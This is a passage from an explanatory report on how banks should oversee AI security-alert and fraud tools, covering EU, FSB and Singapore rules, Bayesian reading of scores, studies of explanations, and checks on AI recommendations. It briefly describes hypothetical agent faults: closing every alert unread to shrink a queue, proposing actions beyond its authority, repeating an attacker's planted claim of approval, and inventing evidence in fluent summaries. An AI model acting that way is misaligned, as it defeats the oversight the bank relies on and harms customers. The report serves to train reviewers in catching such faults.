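Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as a bank that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements resemble the OCC's four conditions, but a firm that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

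### Security and fraud tools outside the high-risk class

Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses that could affect a bank. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but expressly excepts systems used to detect financial fraud. A recital, one of the introductory passages that courts use to interpret the Act, supports the same reading for fraud detection that EU law provides for in financial services.

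Annex III has no category for cybersecurity tools. The nearest entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to a recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool that only sorts a bank's security alerts therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk class.

These exclusions depend on what a system is for, and some tools have more than one purpose. If a bank also used its fraud score to decide whether to lend to someone, it could hardly rely on the fraud exception for the lending decision. Software that watches employees for signs of data theft is also difficult to classify, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A bank would need legal advice on both.

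However, Articles 14 and 26(2) probably do not apply to ordinary fraud detection and alert triage. The EU's one explicit rule on automation bias will therefore cover the review of a loan application but probably not the review of a proposed server isolation. A bank can voluntarily apply the same standard to its SOC, and a vendor that sells both lending and security systems may find it easier to design them alike.

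The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, gives security staff a separate right to training. Since January 2025, Article 13(6) has required financial firms to include security awareness programmes and digital operational resilience training as compulsory modules in staff training. The modules must cover all employees and senior managers, at a level of complexity that matches their jobs. Some small firms follow a simplified regime instead.

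This article of DORA does not mention automation bias. But a SOC analyst who mainly checks an AI's verdicts arguably needs to know how those verdicts go wrong, and a supervisor could reasonably read the requirement to match training to the job as covering this. A bank that taught such an analyst only to avoid phishing emails would have a weak case that it had met the standard.

### International guidance from the FSB and Singapore

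The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final practices for AI on 15 October 2026. They are non-binding guidance for firms. The June consultation draft, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a menu and says they are not intended to set an international standard.

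The FSB's draft says oversight is meaningful, rather than "tick-the-box" compliance, when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The OCC's four conditions do not include incentive. But if a SOC judges its analysts by how many tickets they close, an analyst who spends twenty minutes disproving an AI's verdict will look less productive than a colleague who accepts it. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

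The draft also contains more guidance on training than the OCC's framework appears to. Under the draft, firms should enable staff to assess an AI's outputs and understand its limitations, and should tailor their training to the stage of the system's life they are responsible for. An engineer who sets the threshold for closing alerts would therefore need different training from the analyst who reviews the alerts that remain. The FSB wants monitoring after deployment to be done by people who did not help design the system, since they are more likely to be objective.

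Firms should then check whether the oversight works. The FSB recommends recording overrides and investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, a habit it calls rubber-stamping. In alert triage, where most alerts are harmless, consistent approval is a reason to look further but doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

The FSB and the OCC use "human-on-the-loop" differently, which could confuse a bank that follows both. In the FSB's draft, the term means that a person intervenes periodically or only when necessary, such as when a chatbot alerts staff that a customer seems frustrated. The OCC expects active monitoring, so that arrangement might not satisfy it. For an agent that can isolate machines, a bank should specify who is watching and how quickly that person can act.

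The final version is firmer about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the same text, adds that the intensity of oversight should reflect a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability as well as its risk.

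The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible for reviewer training, since an agent told to reduce the alert queue might close every alert unread, which a manager would not expect of a junior analyst. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A reviewer's knowledge of an agent may therefore become out of date within months, even if the bank has not replaced the agent.

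Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person approve decisions. Firms can do both. Accountability gives a senior manager a good reason to find out whether the reviews work, but it does little for a customer whose account the bank has just wrongly frozen.

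The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, also focuses on senior managers. Its proposed guidelines on AI risk management would make boards and senior management answerable for decisions in lending, risk and fraud. In June 2026 the World Economic Forum reported that public consultation had ended but the guidelines were still proposals. The authority's guidelines are not normally legally binding, but it can consider a firm's compliance when assessing the firm's risk. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the AI, which is closer to the OCC's conditions.

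### Whether a duty of awareness can be enforced

Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that the AI Act's provision on automation bias will be easy to enforce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they note that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the causes of the bias include both a system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many alerts each analyst gets.

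Awareness is also difficult to prove. If a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, she may have followed the AI without thinking, or weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake, and the regulator probably could not tell which from the bank's records. Even if the regulator could show that automation bias was to blame, she might have been aware of the bias, in which case the provider would have met its duty without preventing the error.

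Laux and Ruschemeier therefore question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, rather than only require that people can be aware of it. They propose that the EU's harmonised standards, the technical specifications that providers can follow to show compliance, refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

A regulator can enforce Article 14 of the EU AI Act without proving what any reviewer was thinking, because the article governs how the provider designs and supplies the system. An inspector can check whether the instructions describe the errors the system tends to make, whether the reviewer can reach the underlying evidence from the same screen, and whether the provider tested the design with realistic users. Article 26(2) covers part of what the provider cannot control by requiring the deployer to supply trained people and support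 them. Safety regulators often work this way. They can require a guard on a machine without proving that a particular worker was careless.

This reply is convincing when the provider has done nothing, but weaker when the provider has good instructions, the bank has complete training records, and the reviewers still follow wrong recommendations. Better standards would help only if they included a measure of what reviewers do, such as how many seeded errors they catch. Without one, firms could satisfy the duty with a slide about automation bias. Whether such training changes behaviour is a separate empirical question.

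### Who must be trained

Regulators' training provisions for financial firms vary widely in their legal force, and most of those that already bind are about AI or security in general:

| Provision | Who needs training | In what | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who work with AI systems | AI literacy | Binding, but firms need only take measures to support it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | People who oversee high-risk systems | What they need to oversee the system | Binding from December 2027; probably excludes most fraud detection and alert triage |
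| DORA, Article 13(6) | All employees and senior managers | Security awareness and digital operational resilience | Binding, except for some small firms |
| New York, Part 500 | All personnel, with further training for cybersecurity staff | Cybersecurity awareness, social engineering and relevant risks | Binding on covered firms |
| New York's 2024 AI letter | All personnel, with further training for cybersecurity staff | Attacks that use AI, and how to secure the firm's own AI | Guidance on existing duties |
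| OCC framework, 2026 | Reviewers of generative and agentic AI | No set course, but reviewers may need expertise | Guidance for examiners |
| FSB draft practices, June 2026 | Staff responsible for oversight | Skills suited to their stage of the system's life | Guidance for firms |

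## How to read scores, explanations and written summaries

To oversee an AI system well, a reviewer needs to know what its outputs mean. When the AI escalates an alert, she needs to know how likely it is to be a real attack. It is easy to guess far too high, because the likelihood depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the AI's accuracy.

### How likely an escalated alert is to be real

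Most of the alerts that the invented bank's AI escalates are harmless, even though it escalates 95% of real attacks and closes 90% of harmless alerts.

Of the day's 2,000 alerts, 20 are real attacks. The AI escalates 19 of them and closes one. It also closes 90% of the 1,980 harmless alerts, which is 1,782, and escalates the other 198. The analyst therefore receives 217 alerts, and the share that are real is:

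19 / (19 + 198) ≈ 9%

The AI closes 1,783 alerts, and one of them is a real attack, so a closed alert has about a 0.06% chance of being a real attack.

This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(attack | escalated) = P(escalated | attack) × P(attack) / P(escalated)

For the bank, the probability that an escalated alert is an attack is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.1085, or about 9%. The usual mistake is to confuse this with the 95% probability that an attack is escalated. The escalation is still useful evidence, since it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 9%.

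The result changes sharply with the base rate. Each row below contains 20 real attacks, and the AI's accuracy stays the same:

| Base rate | Alerts received | Real attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 19 | 198 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 19 | 1,998 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 19 | 19,998 | 0.1% |

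The last row uses the base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large SOC. At that rate, analysts using this AI would open about a thousand escalated alerts for every real attack. In a vendor's demonstration where half of the alerts were attacks, about 90% of the same AI's escalations would be real attacks. A bank should therefore ask what share of a vendor's test cases were attacks before relying on the vendor's accuracy figure.

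The table also assumes that the AI is equally accurate at every base rate. But a wave of attacks using methods that were not in the AI's training data could raise the base rate and make it less accurate at the same time.

### Checking what a score means

The 9% is an average across all 217 escalated alerts. A score can separate stronger cases from weaker ones, but the reviewer can read it as a probability only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the alerts that score 0.9 turn out to be real.

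Many scores can't be read as probabilities. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a fraud model at a large online retailer that scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most payments below 500, declines those above 617 and sends the ones in between to analysts. About 15% of the payments in the study were fraudulent, so an analyst who read a score of 550 as a 55% chance of fraud would have overestimated the risk more than threefold.

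A model's training data can cause the same problem. Because real attacks are scarce, engineers often train on a sample with equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correct in that sample, meaning attacks outnumber harmless alerts nine to one at that score. The bank's real queue has 99 harmless alerts for every attack, so the odds that an alert with that score is an attack fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

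A firm can check calibration on its own past cases:

1. Collect past alerts whose true outcome the firm knows, leaving out any that the model learned from.
2. Group them by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9.
3. Compare the average score in each group with the share of alerts that were real.

If 60 of 400 past alerts scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were real, a new alert in that range has about a 15% chance of being real. A reliability diagram plots the average score in each range against the share of alerts that were real, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal.

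The firm can then correct the scores without rebuilding the model. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use two standard methods in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

The hard part of checking calibration is finding out the true outcomes. If the bank records every closed alert as harmless, its low scores will look better calibrated than they are. It could investigate a random sample of closed alerts, but only one in 1,783 is an attack, so a sample of 500 would probably contain none. Analysts' verdicts are also a poor test if the analysts saw the score first and followed it. The bank also has to repeat the check, because a change in the base rate can leave even a well-calibrated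 model miscalibrated.

A language model may write that it is "90% confident" in a verdict. The bank should treat that number like any other score and compare it with past outcomes before anyone relies on it.

### When a probability justifies action

A reviewer cannot decide what to do from a probability alone, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Let *p* be the probability that the attack or fraud is real, *C_FP* the cost of a false positive (acting on a harmless case), and *C_FN* the cost of a false negative (failing to act on a real one). The simplest decision rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

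If the reviewer acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*, because she is wrong only when the case is harmless. If she does not act, it is *p* × *C_FN*. Acting is cheaper when:

*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*)

If missing a real attack does 50 times as much harm as investigating a harmless alert, the probability threshold for investigating is 1/51, or about 2%. If leaving a criminal in control of a customer's account does four times as much harm as wrongly freezing it, the threshold for freezing is 1/5, or 20%. The two ratios use different baselines, since a wrong freeze does far more harm than a wasted investigation.

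Suppose the AI escalates an alert about a customer's online account, and the probability that a criminal has taken over the account is 9%. The analyst should investigate, because 9% is well above the 2% threshold for investigating, but she should not freeze the account yet, because the threshold for that is 20%.

The investigation may change that. Suppose she finds that the login came from a device the customer has never used, which happens in 80% of real takeovers and 10% of harmless cases. Among the 217 escalated alerts, a new device would appear in about 15 of the 19 real takeovers and 20 of the 198 harmless cases. The probability of a real takeover is now 15 in 35, or about 43%, and the freeze is justified. This calculation is valid only if the AI's score did not already include the device. Otherwise the analyst would be counting the same evidence twice.

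Even correct decisions usually cost something. For example, freezing an account that a criminal controls also locks out its owner. If a correct freeze costs *C_TP*, the threshold for freezing becomes *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN* − *C_TP*). With *C_TP* at 1, this threshold rises from 20% to 25%, while the threshold for investigating stays at about 2%.

The cost estimates matter much more. If a missed attack cost 2,000 times as much as an investigation, the threshold for investigating would fall to 0.05%. The alerts that the AI had closed would then be worth investigating too, because their probability of being attacks is slightly higher than that. A bank's managers should set these estimates in advance, with separate ones for a laptop and a payments server, so that analysts don't have to invent them during a night shift.

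Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated such costs for the online retailer, partly by consulting its fraud analysts. They put the cost of wrongly declining a payment at 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the payment's value. They put the cost of approving a fraudulent payment at three times its value, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. If an analyst can only approve or decline, these figures give a threshold of 0.8/3.8, or about 21%.

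### Putting costs into the display

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an alert screen that shows a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain that probability is, and a recommendation based on a cost threshold. They set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

They tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic that includes attacks, using two detection models. Logistic regression is a simple statistical model, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The results below come from fixed rules that stood in for analysts:

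| Rule for escalating | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Proposed display | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The proposed display cut the total cost by 83% with logistic regression and 93% with the random forest, compared with the 0.5 rule. But most of this improvement may come from lowering the threshold to 9%. The simulation did not apply that threshold to raw scores, so it cannot show how much calibration added.

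One safety feature also could not have had any effect. The display escalates highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the 9% threshold, but it defines "highly uncertain" as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every such alert is already far above the threshold.

No analyst took part in the test, although Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 participants. Real analysts might ignore the recommendation, particularly as it produced about 50% more false alarms than the 0.5 threshold with the random forest and 57% more with logistic regression. The cost formula assigns every false alarm the same cost and leaves out how a longer queue affects the reviewer's attention. The proposal is most useful as a reminder that a 0.5 threshold makes sense only if both kinds of mistake cost the same.

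### Explanations and professional fraud analysts

Vendors often add an explanation to a score. The most common kind, feature attribution, lists the details of a case that moved the score most. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a log entry for a failed login. SHAP, a widely used method, would give high values to the phrase "invalid user", the username "admin" and the internet address. The list describes how the model reached its score, but it does not establish that anyone was attacking, because an old script with an outdated username could produce the same entry.

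Two experiments tested such explanations on professional fraud analysts. Both used real payments from the online retailer and involved researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, in which three analysts were asked to approve or decline payments. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, then both with an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP and two similar methods, and showed the six most influential details in red or green.

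In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same three analysts payments they had not seen before. Half of the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, but the second kept the real rate of 15%. It also let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and added fake explanations built from random or irrelevant details.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
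|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and fake explanation | Not tested | Not tested | 81–83% | 56–62 |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it reduced their accuracy in the first and improved it in the second. In the first, analysts with the score were right about half the time. Half of the payments were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts normally saw, so they may have approved too many. The result was also statistically weak, because Jesus and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false finding, while researchers usually accept 5%.

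Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy in the first experiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the second, they did not improve accuracy and made analysts slower. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones. The analysts could tell the fake ones were poor, since they rated the available information much lower, but they made much the same decisions.

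Accuracy is a misleading measure here. Because 15% of payments were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were under any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. It was 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% to 11.6% with the real explanations, though these differences were not statistically significant. Among the explanation methods, LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest loss.

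The explanations did make analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. If a bank asked its analysts whether explanations helped, they would probably say yes.

These results come from only three people, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the changes. The follow-up could also have missed a harm from the explanations. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, but each condition included only about 75 fraudulent payments, too few to tell whether the drop was due to chance.

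### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

A larger experiment helps to show how explanations can improve results without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants accepted correct advice more often when it came with an explanation (74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% without). They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

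Explanations raised overall accuracy mainly because people agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Even the group that received the most information was right only 67% of the time, and would have done better by always following the AI. A bank that adds explanations could see the same rise in accuracy without its reviewers getting any better at catching the AI's mistakes.

Half of the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when these verdicts agreed than when they disagreed. Participants still followed the AI more when they saw the verdicts agree, and overall, those shown the separate verdicts were less likely to reject wrong advice (36% compared with 42%). Security staff could make a similar mistake when an AI lists three detection rules that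 an alert has triggered, because the rules may all have reacted to the same command and so amount to one piece of evidence.

Other studies suggest that the content of an explanation matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contained visible inconsistencies. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong.

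Making people more suspicious is not enough either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a 400-person test of three alternatives: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they mostly did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more correct answers.

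The most relevant experiment for a SOC is also one of the smallest. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants sorted 16 simulated alerts each, four with each kind:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
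| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 |

A counterfactual describes what would change the AI's recommendation, for example that the alert would get a lower priority if the address were not on a threat list. Analysts can check this, which may be why counterfactuals did well. Written rationales were the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much. Every group received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four kinds was better than none. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

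Analysts' stated preferences are a weaker guide. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24, some of them in banking. Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is reasonable if they check the evidence, but risky if they feel reassured just because evidence is provided.

### Why a fluent summary is not evidence

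A language model writes a summary by predicting plausible next words, so it can describe a nonexistent log entry as fluently as a real one. Under Bayes' rule, a finding is evidence of an attack only if it is more likely to appear when the attack is real than when it is not. If the AI writes equally polished summaries for real attacks and false alarms, the polish gives a reviewer no reason to change a 9% estimate that an attack is real.

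People find fluent explanations hard to ignore. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which readers took detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 as a sign of competence and deferred to its recommendations even when they were wrong. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations drew security staff's attention away from the original signal.

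Some systems use a language model to turn feature attributions into ordinary sentences. Ndichu and colleagues see this as a promising way to help analysts, but it adds another source of error. The sentence may misrepresent the attribution, which may itself misrepresent the detection model.

### Tracing each claim to a log entry

A reviewer can test a summary by splitting it into separate claims and finding the log entry behind each one. Rastogi and colleagues provide a sample log that works well as an exercise. It records logins to a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from outside, and transfers of data:

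| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:05:31 | VPN login for jsmith from 198.51.100.23: failure |
| 14:05:45 | VPN login for jsmith from 198.51.100.23: failure |
| 14:06:15 | VPN login for jsmith from 198.51.100.23: success |
| 14:07:00 | Transfer from 198.51.100.23 to 10.0.0.72 begins, 10 MB |
| 14:08:10 | Warning of a suspected large transfer from 198.51.100.23 to 10.0.0.72, 50 MB |

Suppose an AI assistant summarises these entries as follows: "An attacker guessed jsmith's password, logged in from a known malicious address and stole 60 MB of customer data." The sentence contains at least six claims:

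| Claim | Relevant entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone logged in as jsmith from this address | 14:06:15 | Supported |
| An attacker guessed the password | 14:05:31 to 14:06:15 | Not established, since jsmith may have mistyped it twice |
| The address is known to be malicious | None | Needs a search of a threat database |
| The transfers came to 60 MB | 14:07:00 and 14:08:10 | Unclear, since the 50 MB may include the first 10 MB |
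| The data left the bank | 14:07:00 and 14:08:10 | Contradicted, since the data went from an outside address to an internal one |
| The data belonged to customers | None | Unsupported |

As written, the entries in this log record incoming data, though Rastogi and colleagues list data theft among the risks and further investigation might find it. The analyst should check how the monitoring software records direction before she tells anyone that the bank has lost customer data. The case is still worth investigating because an intruder could have been uploading tools, which would call for a different response than data theft.

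The analyst should check the summary's claims against the log herself, searching by account and time, because the AI may have misquoted an entry or cited one that does not exist. She should also read the entries just before and after, in case the summary left out something important. A claim with no matching entry may still be true, since the bank may not collect the log that would confirm it, but she should not act on it until she finds other evidence.

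A reviewer with two minutes per alert cannot trace every sentence to its source, so she should start with the claims the proposed action depends on. If the assistant recommends disabling jsmith's account, the key claim is that someone else used it. Calling jsmith on a number from the staff directory might settle that faster than checking the logs.

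## How to recognise an inappropriate recommendation

A recommendation can be inappropriate even when every sentence in the AI's summary matches a log entry. The AI may have searched incomplete logs, or it may have identified an attack correctly but proposed a response that would stop the bank's payments. Reviewers who know the common faults can look for signs of each.

### Seven faults and their signs

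| Fault | Example | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or stale data | The AI finds no outgoing traffic from a laptop, but the firewall stopped sending logs an hour before the alert | The newest log entry is older than the alert |
| Unfamiliar case | The bank buys a smaller lender, and the AI mistakes that lender's backup software for ransomware | The device, software or type of customer is new to the bank |
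| Missing business context | The AI recommends holding a company's payments because it sent 900 in an hour, on the day it pays bonuses | One phone call could explain the activity |
| Invented or misread evidence | The AI treats the bank's own security scanner as an outside attacker | A detail has no source, or the source means something else |
| Disproportionate action | The AI finds advertising software on a payments server and recommends isolating the server | A smaller action would stop the same harm |
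| Action beyond the system's authority | An assistant that may isolate laptops proposes disabling a director's account | The action or its target is not on the list of what the system may do |
| Manipulated input | A suspicious email claims that the security team has approved it, and the AI repeats the claim | The only source for a reassurance is something the suspected attacker could have written |

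Missing data is easy to overlook because a search returns the same empty result whether nothing happened or nobody recorded it. When an AI reports "no evidence" of an intruder, the reviewer should check which logs it searched and for what period. For example, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a system that searched 30 minutes of logs and retrieved at most five rows per database query. Such limits keep the results short enough for a language model to use, but an intruder who arrived the day before would not appear in them.

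A high score offers little reassurance in an unfamiliar case, because the past cases the bank used to check the scores' calibration may include nothing similar. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on alert screening and found persistent gaps in the evidence that these systems work outside the environments where researchers tested them. A burst of similar alerts just after a software rollout is a good reason to suspect that the system is scoring cases unlike those used to check it.

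Business context usually comes from people, as when analysts at the university SOC recognised students' tunnelling software. But an intruder can also offer a plausible explanation. If an analyst emails the owner of a compromised account about a strange login, the intruder may be the one who replies. The analyst should instead phone the owner on a number from the staff directory.

Eilertsen and colleagues' sample output contains evidence that a reviewer could easily misread. Their system correctly identified an attack from 286 failed logins to one user's account, and listed the source address, 127.0.0.1, as an indicator of compromise. Every computer uses that address to refer to itself, so it does not reveal where the attacker was. A reviewer who accepted the verdict and tried to block the address would not have stopped anyone, and might have broken software on the server.

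The reviewer has to ask what an action would stop from working, and whether a smaller step would be enough, to tell if it is disproportionate. For the advertising software on the payments server, blocking the one outside address the software contacts might be enough until the bank can clean the server overnight.

Authority can be hard to judge when a recommendation combines several actions. An assistant might propose to "isolate the laptop and reset the department's passwords" with a single approve button, although it is permitted only to isolate the laptop. The reviewer may not be authorised to reset the passwords either, in which case she needs to pass that action to someone who is.

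Manipulated input can cause any of the other faults, so the most useful sign of it is where the evidence came from. An attacker can write anything in an email, a file name or a support ticket. Logs from a separate system that the attacker has not reached are much harder to change, so they deserve more weight.

### A four-step check

A reviewer can look for these faults with a short procedure:

1. Read the original alert before the AI's verdict, and note a first view in a few words.
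2. Find one relevant piece of evidence that the AI did not supply.
3. Set out the best innocent account of the facts and the best hostile one, and look for evidence that fits one much better than the other.
4. Accept, change or reject the recommendation, or ask for more investigation, and record which evidence settled it.

Forming a view first should weaken anchoring, and it reduced over-reliance in some trials. The outside evidence in the second step matters because a reviewer who looks only at what the AI selected cannot discover what it left out.

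In the earlier payments laptop example, a detection model has escalated the 2:10 a.m. command, and a language model's draft describes it as routine maintenance and recommends closing the alert. The analyst reads the raw command first and writes "downloads a file, reason unclear". She then checks whether the same command ran on any other computers, which the draft does not mention.

The command probably ran on many machines at once if the IT department's management software started it, but only on this laptop if someone opened a malicious attachment. The number of machines that ran it therefore helps to distinguish the innocent explanation from the hostile one. An entry in the maintenance calendar is weaker evidence, because if the department does maintenance every Tuesday night, an attack on a Tuesday night would have a matching entry too.

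For this comparison, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of real attacks to harmless cases:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | attack) / P(finding | harmless)

At the invented bank, the odds that an escalated alert is an attack are 19 to 198, or about 9%. Suppose a command like this runs on many machines at once in 60% of harmless cases and 5% of attacks, since some attackers strike many machines together. If the analyst finds it on 40 other computers, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.8%, below the 2% threshold for investigating. If she finds it only on this laptop, the probability rises to about 19%. She will rarely know these percentages, but she can still ask whether the finding is more likely in an attack or in a harmless case.

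The analyst should also be able to finish without choosing either account. *SherAgent*, a 2026 paper on automating attack investigations, describes how analysts who find nothing widen the search or try another lead, then record a failed investigation if every lead runs out. Recording the failure is much safer than closing the alert as benign, because a later reader will know the question is still open.

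Because reviewers have little time per alert, a bank could require the full procedure only before a reviewer approves an action that is hard to reverse or closes an alert on a critical system. For other alerts, reviewers could just read the original first, which takes only a few seconds.

### Evidence for structured investigation

The most direct evidence that structure helps people comes from an experiment in a commercial SOC. First-tier analysts there, as elsewhere, relied mainly on unwritten knowledge, and their methods varied widely. For *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with the SOC to design a four-stage process for collecting and analysing information about network alerts, then tested it with ten of these analysts. Those who followed the process were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert accurately.

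That is a large effect on working professionals, but the sample was very small. The ratio also doesn't show how accurate the analysts became, since accuracy would improve 2.5 times whether it rose from 20% to 50% or from 36% to 90%. The experiment tested how analysts investigate alerts, and a process that helps them investigate from the beginning may help less once they have read an AI's answer.

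Eilertsen and colleagues, at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tested whether a fixed workflow helps language models. They used logs from one web server, recorded during an attack that included password guessing and during a quiet period. The alert was fictional and consisted only of the words "Suspicious behaviour".

In the baseline version, a language model received the alert and an overview of the network logs, with totals and the most common addresses, and gave a verdict. The full workflow added an investigation:

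1. A language model chose up to four prepared database queries, could write one of its own, and picked keywords to search for in other logs.
2. Ordinary software ran the searches.
3. The same model, with new instructions, summarised the results.
4. With a third set of instructions, the model gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round of searches.

The researchers ran each version 100 times with each of four models. The table gives the share of runs that ended in the correct verdict:

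| Model | Attack: overview only | Attack: workflow | Quiet period: overview only | Quiet period: workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

On the attack logs, average accuracy rose from zero to 93%. The baseline was less dangerous than the zero suggests. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models wrongly classified the attack as benign, but their detailed results show that 66% of those verdicts were "uncertain", which was the right answer for a model given only a vague alert and some totals.

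The workflow tested in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* retrieved log entries that the baseline model never saw, including the failed logins. The article attributes the improvement almost entirely to structure, on the mistaken grounds that both versions had the same data. The experiment supports looking for more evidence before deciding, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the fixed steps and how much from the extra evidence.

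Without the workflow, Gemma labelled every log benign, so it scored 100% on the harmless quiet-period logs and missed every attack. A bank that tested it on an ordinary week's alerts might have thought it excellent. GPT-5-mini labelled every harmless log "uncertain" even with the workflow, so a person would have had to review all of them.

The models were small and cheap, and one dated from March 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The 100 runs all used the same attack logs, so they measure how consistently a model handled one attack. A different attack could produce very different results.

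### When two systems agree

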